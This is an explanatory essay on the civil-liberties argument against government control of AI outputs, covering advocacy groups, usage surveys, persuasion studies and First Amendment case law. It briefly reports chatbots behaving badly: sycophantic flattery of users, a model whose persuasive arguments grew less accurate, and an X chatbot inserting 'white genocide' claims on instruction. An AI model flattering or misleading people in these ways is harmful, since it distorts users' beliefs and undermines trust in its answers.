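# The civil-liberties case for protecting AI speech from state control

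## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The civil-liberties case for protecting AI speech holds that governments should have very little power over what AI systems tell their users. It opposes state control, meaning government power to require, forbid or steer AI outputs (the text, images and other content a system produces in response to a user) through law or informal pressure. Most of the argument so far has taken place in the United States, because most of the litigation has, but the worry would make sense under any government.

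Greg Lukianoff heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonprofit that goes to court for speakers of every political leaning. He gave a short version of the argument in his written statement to Congress, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*. He warned that a "regulatory panic" could leave a small number of Americans deciding for everyone else which ideas, and even which questions, to permit in the name of "safety" or "alignment". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its makers intend, and much of it is teaching a model what to refuse. The suspicion is that a government able to require models to refuse dangerous requests will go on to require other refusals too.

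Lukianoff also feared a government monopoly on the most advanced AI systems. He thought regulatory capture was more likely, with the largest firms bending regulation to their own benefit and ending up as a "government-empowered oligopoly". Both fears rest on his view that knowledge comes from an arduous and "necessarily de-centralized" process of testing and retesting, in which even wrong-headed expression is worth having because it carries information about the world. He also addressed the question of why a few private companies should dominate instead. He answered that existing models already carry the biases of the expert class, and that only competition from other models would keep those biases from becoming official fact.

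### The premises

Broken into steps, the case runs as follows.

1. AI is becoming one of the main media through which people get information and work out what they think.
2. Whoever can dictate the outputs of AI systems can therefore shape what people believe.
3. Governments that hold this power will use it to favour their own views.
4. Heavy regulation, even when it has no obvious connection with speech, favours the large companies that already exist.
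5. A few companies that depend on the government's goodwill are easier to control than many that do not.
6. So the law should protect AI outputs strongly, and anyone who proposes safety rules for AI must weigh them against these dangers.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer then at the think tank TechFreedom, supplies the most vivid argument for the second premise. In *AI + 1A* (2026) Barthold recalls Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which Soviet librarians thin out the shelves and bring in new histories to replace the old. A language model under government control would be the same library, Barthold writes, except that the state could rewrite it "quickly, silently, and at scale". The comparison has something to it. A purge of books leaves gaps on the shelf and old copies in people's homes, while hardly anyone keeps a copy of last year's chatbot. (The exception is the open-weight model,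 whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep.)

The third premise requires only that some government will at some point abuse the power, so it can be held without a low opinion of any particular administration. In a shorter essay, *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold advises readers to "picture a government run not by your friends, but by your enemies". In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE imagines a student using AI for a school project on racial integration in the military, and asks whether officials could order every AI system to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War. The example came from recent news that federal agencies had removed some of that history from their own material.

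Premises 1 to 3 concern censorship, while premises 4 and 5 concern market structure, and a reader can accept one set without the other. Someone might think that no official should ever tell a chatbot what to say about Gaza, and also that safety audits of the biggest developers would do little harm to competition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, holds something close to this combination. It defends the speech rights of chatbot users in court, but in a newsletter it also opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that the states' efforts are necessary to protect people while Congress has not acted.

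The second premise also poses a problem for the argument. If control over outputs shapes belief, AI companies already have that control, and the people who make this case mostly want the law to protect the companies' choices. Part of the reply is that a company cannot fine or jail anyone for disagreeing with it. The other part, from Lukianoff, is that rival models will check one another, which depends heavily on the market staying open. The premises about large companies therefore matter more to the argument than they first appear to.

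### Where a model's answers take shape

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and composes its replies piece by piece. People make choices that affect those replies at several stages, and a state can apply pressure at any of them. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and CDT described these stages in a friend-of-the-court brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The brief came after a federal judge in Florida declined, at that point in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

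The first thing a state could control is training data. Developers decide which books, websites and images a model learns from, and often pay people to label them. A government could order developers to include or exclude material, but it can also bypass them by filling the web with its own. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state-run or heavily state-influenced news outlets and measured how much of this material appears in the web data that models train on. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. Developers can filter such material out, but they may rely on a government's judgement to do so. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of TildeOpen, an open multilingual model, screen out Russian state propaganda, and it points to the web domains that Latvia's media regulator has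 restricted. The example shows how an official blacklist can influence what a model learns, even if many readers will approve of this one.

The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which human reviewers compare the model's draft answers and rate them against the company's standard, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. As EFF notes, a company could tell reviewers to reward answers critical of abortion and penalise information about how to get one. It could do the reverse. Many developers also write a model specification, which sets out rules for the model's behaviour. A law that prescribed the rating standard or a clause of the specification would affect every later conversation on the subject.

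System instructions work faster. They are text that the developer or operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model what role to play and what to stress. EFF's example is the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because programmers had instructed it to emphasise the subject. The last method is to use filters and canned refusals, which block requests or answers on listed topics. Many commercial chatbots already use them to avoid political figures or international conflicts.

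These methods differ in how easily a user would notice them. A refusal is obvious, and a clumsy system instruction tends to be noticeable, as the one at X was. A slant in the ratings or a gap in the training data may be undetectable from any single answer, so a government that wanted to persuade people without their knowledge would do better to intervene at the earlier stages. FIRE argues that the law must therefore protect the whole process of making speech, and quotes Justice Antonin Scalia: "Control any cog in the machine, and you can halt the whole apparatus."

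In its brief, EFF cites OpenAI's rule that its model should not give actionable steps for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as evidence that model specifications are full of editorial judgements. If a company's decision to refuse such requests is expression, then a law that compels the refusal regulates expression, and the government would have to justify it as such, though it might do so easily. The argument therefore reaches well beyond political censorship. The legal protection that would stop an official from deleting references to the Tuskegee Airmen also applies, at least at the first step, to a rule against helping someone culture anthrax.

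### What free-speech law restrains

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies. A teaching outline from Cleveland State University, *First Amendment*, has students check for government action first, because the amendment does not apply without it. So a user whose chatbot declines to discuss an election has no constitutional complaint against its maker. FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* goes further and treats the maker's refusal as an editorial decision that the amendment protects, however much the public may criticise it.

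When a government restricts speech, a court usually first asks whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbots discussing abortion would be content-based. A ban on chatbots criticising abortion would also discriminate by viewpoint, because it restricts only one side of the debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech*, the Supreme Court has sometimes struck down viewpoint-based laws without applying the usual test, because the risk that they suppress unpopular ideas is so great. A rule against chatbots sending unprompted messages at night, whatever their subject, would probably be content-neutral.

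The test a court applies to a speech restriction depends largely on whether the restriction is based on content. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* says such a rule must promote "a compelling interest" and be "the least restrictive means" of doing so, a test few laws survive. Content-neutral rules usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its aim, and many of them pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* explains that advertising and other commercial speech typically get the milder test as well. FIRE's explainer states that any restriction on the expressive use of AI must serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little expression as necessary, which is too broad as a description of current law. Much of the litigation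 over AI will be about which test a given rule should face.

Courts are especially wary of prior restraint, which requires people to get government permission before they publish. The ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026) lists it as a burden on speech separately from content-based, viewpoint-based and vague or overbroad rules. A law that required developers to get a licence before releasing a model would likely be compared to prior restraint.

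The main categories of unprotected speech are fraud, defamation, true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action and speech integral to a crime, and FIRE accepts that these exceptions apply to AI as they do to anything else. In its example, a user who has ChatGPT write a story about Lukianoff burning down FIRE's office and then passes it off as true is as liable for defamation as someone who typed the story by hand. In April 2026, Lukianoff returned to the point with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in the institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*. They would prosecute "fraud as fraud, extortion as extortion", and they object only to a broad regime that supervises in advance what AI systems may say.

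The nearest counterpart outside the United States is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any medium. Governments that have joined the treaty may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

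### Who makes the case

FIRE, EFF and CDT are nonprofits that were defending online speech long before chatbots existed. TechFreedom and the Cato Institute bring a libertarian distrust of regulation in general. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has a commercial stake in the outcome. In April 2026 it joined CCIA (2026), another industry group, in a brief supporting Anthropic, the defendant in a copyright suit. The camps overlap in staff. Barthold, for example, wrote *AI + 1A* at TechFreedom in March 2026 and was a litigation fellow at NetChoice by September.

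The America First Policy Institute, a right-leaning think tank that wants stronger protection for children, complains that technology companies "and their proxies" raise First Amendment defences to thwart any regulation. The companies' self-interest does not make the argument wrong, and groups with no AI product to sell make much of the same argument. The limits those groups put on it are more informative than the companies' motives.

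These advocates disagree about how much regulation to allow. Barthold holds that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, trigger strict scrutiny and fail it. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) says officials should use existing law first and keep any new rule narrow and aimed at conduct. It objects even to compulsory labels on lawful AI-generated content. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) is milder. It warns that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it, but accepts that legislators can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which exists to defend free expression, has gone to court on the government's side. Elon Musk's company xAI has brought a First Amendment challenge to a California law that makes developers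 disclose information about their training data, and the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* defends the law.

The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) invited speakers representing three of these positions to a briefing for congressional staff on September 22, 2026: Barthold for NetChoice, Kate Ruane for CDT, and Megan Iorio for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that often sides with regulators. Earlier that year, EPIC (2026) had filed a brief supporting California against TikTok, Meta and Google.

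All three panellists started from the danger of government control. Iorio, the least friendly of them to the companies, said that people in government always want to control which information and viewpoints a new medium carries, and called this probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field. None of them argued that a chatbot has rights of its own. Ruane and Barthold both put the user's right to receive information ahead of the developer's right to shape it. Barthold said he had deliberately ranked the companies' rights third, after the rights of listeners and the right to use tools of speech.

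The three disagreed about design. Barthold argued that nearly every choice in building a chatbot is expressive, including whether it has a sense of humour and how readily it contradicts a user who is wrong. On that view, a law against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, would be a law about speech. Iorio said that some of the things developers do are expressive, "but a lot of them are not", and that the whole difficulty lies in telling them apart and working out how government could step in to protect people from harm. Ruane had no doubt that speech interests exist but stressed that the First Amendment has always had limits. She thought it was unsettled whether the company that built the model, the one that deployed it, or a third that wrote its safety policies should answer for harm caused by a chatbot's information. She also asked how the amendment applies to an AI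 agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. Barthold, the most confident of the three about chatbots, had already acknowledged that with agents things get "quite complicated".

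## How far AI has become the way people get information and think

The civil-liberties case begins with a claim about three habits. People ask AI for facts, read AI summaries of what others have published, often without having asked for them, and use AI to work out or write up their own thoughts. A government that controlled AI outputs would gain something different from each habit, and the evidence for each also differs.

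Advocates often cite a July 2025 survey of 1,437 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Barthold draws on it to write that 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, use AI to find information, and that those numbers "will only grow". The AP's story, carried by Florida Politics, says these people do so "at least some of the time". But the pollsters' own summary, AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), reports only that 60% had *ever* done it, which would include someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back. The poll therefore shows how many people had tried AI for this purpose by the summer of 2025, but very little about how many relied on it.

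### Asking for facts

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 42% use them to search for information. The 42% is well below AP-NORC's 60%, even though Pew's survey was later. The most likely reason is that Pew asked about chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI in general, so people who had only read the AI answer at the top of a Google page could say yes.

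Polls disagree even more about how often people use AI. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that in polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos, only 8% used AI at least six days a week in March, rising to 19% by August. It is hard to believe that the February and March figures are both right. The polls all show use rising, but any single percentage deserves some suspicion.

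The best evidence on the trend comes from a survey that the Reuters Institute at Oxford has run every year since 2024. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports the latest results, and the table covers the six countries surveyed every year.

| Share of adults who, in the past week, used generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| for anything | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
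| to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) draws on about 2,000 people per country from online panels, who probably use AI somewhat more than the general population. That might raise the figures in all three columns, but it would not explain why use for information more than tripled in two years.

The companies' own counts are larger still. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

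The best source on what people type into AI chatbots is still *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists. It used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, excluding business accounts and users under 18. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of use. Seeking information made up 24%, up from 14% a year earlier, and writing another 24%. Most topics were mundane, and "seeking information" includes recipes and shopping.

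The premise that AI has become the way people get information is weakest for news, which a censor would care about most. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. But 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Worldwide, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly and 1% call AI their main news source. Press Gazette reported from the same research that weekly use for news had not risen in the United States (6%) or Britain (4%).

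Most Americans also say they distrust AI's information, with 76% telling Quinnipiac University (2026) that they can trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. Yet Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The figures differ partly because the sceptics include people who never use AI. Asked why they used AI, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People who want a quick answer have little reason to check it, which should worry anyone who fears a subtle slant more than an obvious falsehood.

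### Reading through a filter

Many people who never open a chatbot still read AI text when they search. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of American adults came across these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that people may have become better at noticing them. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read the summaries.

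AI search summaries reach the broadest audience AI has, and that audience is largely involuntary because the search company decides when a summary appears. They also somewhat weaken the claim that people still use plenty of other sources, because even when a summary draws on a dozen newspapers, the model selects which ones to mention and summarizes what they say. For now, Google does not show its summaries for searches directly about breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute, although it does for background questions about the same events.

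Chatbots also do this filtering when asked. The institute found that, of the people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. That last use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor. People there seem to be using AI to get around a compromised press. A government that could shape the chatbot's answers could influence whether users trust the news sources that criticize it.

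Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and nearly half of those (4% of all respondents) say they always or often click through to the original story. For search engines, the figure is 19% of all respondents. Chatbot users are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify something. But they are early adopters with a strong interest in news, and the habit may not last as less interested people join them.

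### Thinking and writing with help

Lukianoff and Thierer say AI systems are "rapidly becoming part of how people learn, research, write, and reason". A large minority of people clearly do use AI for writing. In AP-NORC's 2025 poll, 40% of adults had used AI to come up with ideas and 34% had used it to write emails. Pew found in 2026 that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

People's use of AI to reason is harder to measure than their use of it to get information. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text that the user had supplied, so in most of these cases the user already had something to say. The study also sorted messages by intent. It classed 49% as "asking", meaning that the user wanted information or advice to inform a decision, while 40% asked the model to produce something. A person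 who asks whether to take a job, or how to answer an angry letter from a landlord, is in some sense thinking with the model. But "asking" also includes many questions that most people wouldn't call reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that a writing assistant can shift its user's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. Those people favoured that side more, both in their writing and in a later survey. The experiment covered only one topic, used an old model, and did not establish how long the shift lasted. Still, it is the closest thing to a test of Barthold's warning that a state-controlled model asked to help with a petition might subtly redirect the argument.

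The claim about filtering has the strongest support, since most American adults now read AI summaries. The claim about facts holds for about half of adults in rich countries, and use is growing fast. AI is a common writing aid, but the claim that it has become a main way of thinking is mostly conjecture. On current figures, it is not the main way people follow politics anywhere the Reuters Institute has studied.

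### Whether outputs change beliefs

The argument depends on AI influencing what people think, not just on heavy use. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested this influence in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to argue for a position, then measured participants' agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with those of people who had not heard the case.

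One conversation of about nine minutes with a leading model of the time moved opinion by roughly ten points. A static message by the same model had a smaller effect. The conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, so the back-and-forth itself matters. Most of the effect had faded a month later, but 36% to 42% remained, which is a lot for such a short chat.

The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but it reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. These results are troubling for someone worried about state control, because users cannot see the further training that had the largest effect,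 and a government could use it without keeping a file on each citizen.

Voters in a real election were harder to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved closer to ten points. Americans had presumably already heard most of the arguments about Trump. If so, a state-controlled model would do the most damage on subjects that people know little about, such as a foreign war or an obscure bill.

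Persuasion by AI can also leave people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking with a chatbot that rebutted a conspiracy theory reduced participants' belief in it by about a fifth on average, for at least two months. A rule that kept chatbots from disagreeing with their users would prevent this benefit.

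These results may not carry over directly to government control. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the chatbot was openly arguing for a position on one issue. A slanted assistant would influence people who had asked about something else, perhaps only by leaving things out. Each answer would probably do less than a nine-minute argument, but there would be thousands of answers. None of these experiments tested that, or how beliefs change when a model declines to discuss a subject, as researchers have measured Chinese models doing. It seems safe to say that AI outputs can move political opinions, but the effect under a real censorship regime could be much smaller or much larger than ten points.

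### From an important medium to a dangerous power

Importance alone does not make state control dangerous. Most people are content for governments to run the water supply, for example. The case against state control of AI speech also depends on facts about speech and about governments.

Even a modest persuasive effect from AI is worrying if a government can control what models say. Governments have a stake in many of the questions people ask, such as whether a war is going well or whether a minister lied. A law about AI outputs would push every model that obeys it in the same direction at once, whereas readers of a slanted newspaper can buy a different one. A slant put in during training is also hard to notice. The effect would therefore reach a large part of the public and always favor the same side, and few people would be in a position to correct it.

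Lukianoff and Thierer also argue that a model trained to dodge or lie about taboo subjects becomes less trustworthy on everything else. They take this point from an essay by Cameron Berg, who runs an AI research nonprofit. They offer no measurements to support it. The claim is plausible, but the inference doesn't depend on it.

The objection that people still have many sources is largely right for news, and it makes the most dramatic version of the argument, in which the state rewrites the past by rewriting an AI system, look premature. But people who use AI for information told the Reuters Institute's researchers that they now use search engines and news less, and other sources are a weak check on AI if people stop visiting them.

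Critics can also point out that users can switch between AI systems. Simon and colleagues found that weekly users turn to about two systems on average, so many people already have a second opinion. Switching is a good remedy for one company's bias, or for official pressure on one company, provided that users find out about it. It does much less against a law that binds every provider in the country, because the remaining alternatives are foreign services and open-weight models, which few people will go to the trouble of using. Use is also uneven across the market. Pew found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

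It is harder to answer the objection that AI's persuasive power is itself a reason to regulate it. If nine minutes with a chatbot can move someone ten points, with many false claims in the conversation, a company that wanted to sway an election has a powerful tool, and the public has a reason to want protection from it. Barthold replies that "we protect speech precisely because it is powerful". Courts have not always reasoned that way. In *Red Lion*, a 1969 case that Barthold calls a stain on the Supreme Court's record, the justices let the federal government require balanced coverage from broadcasters because the airwaves had room for only a few of them. Barthold thinks the scarcity argument was nonsense even then. It would be hard to apply to AI, where new models appear every month, but easier if nearly everyone ends up using the same two or three.

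The evidence on persuasion supports both worries, so it cannot settle the matter by itself, but it can help to distinguish between kinds of rule. A law could require a chatbot's operator to disclose that a campaign had paid for the chatbot to argue for a candidate. This would address the danger that Hackenburg and Lin measured, and no official would have to decide which candidate deserved the better argument. If a law instead required "balanced" answers about the candidates, a government official would have to decide what counts as balance.

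## Whose rights are at stake when an AI answers

A court reviewing a law that made chatbots give "balanced" answers about election candidates would need to know whose freedom the law restricted. Constitutional rights belong to people, and hardly anyone in this debate thinks a chatbot is a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) says that AI, like toasters, blankets and dogs, has no First Amendment rights. He still concludes that the government could not forbid AI to criticise the president, because the ban would violate the rights of the AI's human users.

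Advocates of protection argue that the rights at stake belong to three groups: people who read AI outputs, people who use AI to create their own speech, and companies that decide how a model behaves. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made an early scholarly case for protection in a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) covers all three groups. Barthold's March 2026 paper, the fullest piece of advocacy, concentrates on readers and developers.

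### Readers

The Supreme Court has said since 1943 that freedom of speech includes a right to receive it. The closest precedent for chatbots is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard requesting it. Corliss Lamont challenged this requirement over a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him, and won. The Court relied on his rights as the addressee, so it did not have to decide whether the publisher in Peking had any.

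*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is probably a less useful precedent. Officers searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three pornographic films instead, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Court overturned the conviction, saying that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what to read or watch. Barthold admits that the opinion rests partly on the privacy of the home, but he thinks this does little harm to his argument because people talk to chatbots at home too.

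Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer an argument a government might make, that readers have a right only to whatever is available and so it is free to regulate the developer. Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a seller liable for every book would carry fewer books, lawful ones included, so that his burden "would become the public's burden". The same incentive is stronger for an AI company, which cannot read its model's answers in advance as a bookseller could read his stock. But *Smith* faulted the ordinance for punishing a seller who didn't know what a book contained, and a state may still punish one who does.

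Volokh considers readers' interests the strongest reason for protecting AI outputs. He points out that the dead, like AI systems, have no constitutional rights, yet a state that banned Aristotle would violate the rights of anyone who wanted to read him.

### Users and developers

Many people use AI to produce something they will then say themselves. Volokh compares this to filming the police. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to record officers in public because the recording can become part of what someone says later, even though the act of recording communicates nothing. Barthold cites a Minnesota tax on newspapers' bulk purchases of paper and ink, which the state insisted was a regulation of supplies. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. The argument covers much ordinary use, since most writing requests to ChatGPT concern text the user already has.

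The developers' claim rests on editorial control, the right of someone who selects and shapes content to decide what it says. In *Hurley* (1995) the Court upheld the right of the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to turn away a gay group, even though they let almost anyone march and the parade had no single message. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. A majority said that compiling and arranging other people's material is "expressive activity of its own". Barthold concedes that the Court did not need to say this, because it sent the cases back to the lower courts on another ground. He thinks the principle plainly covers a company that picks training data and trains a model to prefer some answers to others.

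Barthold cites Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He says people were angry at Google because they understood that the pictures expressed opinions Google controlled. Their anger is better evidence of control than of expression, since people also get angry at carmakers. Barthold has a better answer to those who call a chatbot a mere product. He says a book is also a product, and a dangerous message doesn't make it defective.

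Developers have been reluctant to claim their models' outputs as their own speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, observe that no large AI company has said its model speaks for it, and that Google tells business customers that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. This reluctance makes sense given the risk of liability. Volokh argues that a company can be liable when its model defames someone, that a general warning about errors will not protect it, and that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what others post, does not cover text the company's own program composed. A company can have editorial rights over words it disagrees with, as a newspaper does over its letters page. But if it calls the output its own speech when challenging a law, it will find it hard to claim the output is nobody's speech when someone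 sues for libel.

### The case that nobody is speaking

The no-speech position is that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, because no person communicates through them. Peter Salib carefully defended it in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* in 2024. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, and he worries that strong protection would block safety rules. He argues by ruling out the possible speakers one at a time.

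Salib first considers whether a model's outputs are the speech of the people who created it. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border guard for a totalitarian state, built the game to say something about totalitarianism. The makers of GPT-4 wanted a system that could produce almost any text. It can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, for example, though OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message about them. Salib argues that training a model in good values doesn't make its outputs its creators' speech, just as teaching a child to be kind doesn't make her words her mother's. The child may still say that she loves an aunt whom her mother can't stand.

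The output is not the user's speech either. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the haiku is Betty's speech, even if Amber asks for a sensuous one. (GPT-4 wrote the haiku in Salib's article.) Amber can make it her own speech by chanting it as she walks down the street. But a rule about what a model may generate applies before she has seen the poem or adopted it.

The model has no First Amendment claim to the speech either. Foreigners outside the country have no First Amendment rights, however much they might add to American debate, and in 1983 a federal appeals court refused to recognize such rights for a talking cat called Blackie. Salib says a corporation derives its rights from the people in it, so the *New York Times* can object to censorship because its reporters could. If no person speaks through the model, the company has no speech rights to assert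 in the model's output.

The argument depends on its claim about creators, which is persuasive for an answer about rootworms but much less so where a developer has chosen the answer, as with the "white genocide" instruction at X. *Hurley* also weighs against Salib's argument, since the parade organisers had no particular message and still won. Salib wrote before the Court decided *Moody*, and he treats editorial cases as covering material that a publisher has already received and decided to transmit. A developer, unlike a parade organiser who can look at a banner before it joins the march, never sees the answer before it goes out.

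Barthold thinks this sort of difference should not matter. He points out that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would fall, and that a camera produces most of what we see in a photograph. He warns that if courts start measuring how much human choice is enough, they will never finish. He would ask only whether there was some human choice in the process and whether the result is expressive. But Pollock looked at the canvas before he exhibited it, which in Salib's terms is adoption. So the examples don't quite cover a text that goes straight from the model to a stranger.

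### How much protection would remain

Salib would still give AI outputs some protection because people with rights want to hear them. He bases the strength of that protection on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law that excluded advocates of communism. The Court accepted that the case involved the professors' rights as listeners but ruled against them because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Salib thinks roughly that test should apply to limits on AI outputs. It is far easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny.

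Sunstein takes the same case to show that listeners have rights even when the speaker has none, and he attributes the result to the government's unusual power over its borders. Salib replies that a foreign union organiser accused of communism won *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), which was also an immigration case. The organiser was already in the United States and so had speech rights of his own, which Salib thinks explains the difference. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration in which the Court let California refuse journalists' requests for face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

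Salib has more trouble with *Lamont*, where the source was foreign and the listener won. In a footnote he says the case was really about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The postcard requirement did have that flaw, but the Court described the rule as a limit on "the addressee's First Amendment rights", which sounds like a right to get one's mail. A ban on an AI output also removes the text itself, whereas Americans could still read Mandel's books and prisoners could still write letters to reporters. The readers' claim therefore looks stronger than Salib allows, though Sunstein, who favours it, calls it an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from AI.

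In *Mandel*, the Court let stand a law that excluded people for their opinions, so anyone worried about state control should be alarmed to see the same test applied to AI. Salib does require the government's reason to be honest, and he cites *Pico* (1982), a school library case in which the leading opinion said officials may not act in a "narrowly partisan or political" way. A ban on criticising the president would probably fail even by his standard, but a ban on "foreign propaganda" defended on grounds of national security might well pass.

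When people use AI as a tool, such as for proofreading or brainstorming, Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny to regulation, as courts do to rules on loudspeakers or burning draft cards. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would instead protect AI tools fully, as courts protect the internet. Salib also relies on *City of Renton* (1986), which upheld special zoning for adult cinemas because the city aimed to prevent crime nearby. He infers that a rule can depend on what an output contains and still escape strict scrutiny. The analogy is shaky because the crime Renton wanted to prevent did not come from anything audiences learned from the films, whereas the harm from a dangerous AI answer usually comes from what the reader learns.

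### Certainty and intent

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who also defend the no-speech position, argue that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning that a speaker knows what she is saying when she says it. By their test, nobody at an AI company is speaking when a model answers a user, because nobody there knows what the answer will be.

Atkinson and colleagues accept that criterion and add that speech requires intent, which only a sentient, self-aware human being can have. In their view, paint that someone accidentally spills on paper isn't speech, but a portrait made with the same paint is. They argue that because a model has no intent, its users have little or no right to receive its output, just as nobody has a First Amendment right to listen to a parrot or to contemplate a meaningful-looking rock that the city wants to remove.

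But the comparison with a rock leaves out the purpose Volokh sees in the right to listen, which is to let citizens weigh arguments and make up their minds. People can use a chatbot for that, for example by asking it whether a war is going well. Atkinson and colleagues also allow that an output may become speech if the developer directs the model towards a particular message. Oddly, a company that tuned its chatbot to praise one party could then have a better claim to protection than one that merely tried to make it accurate.

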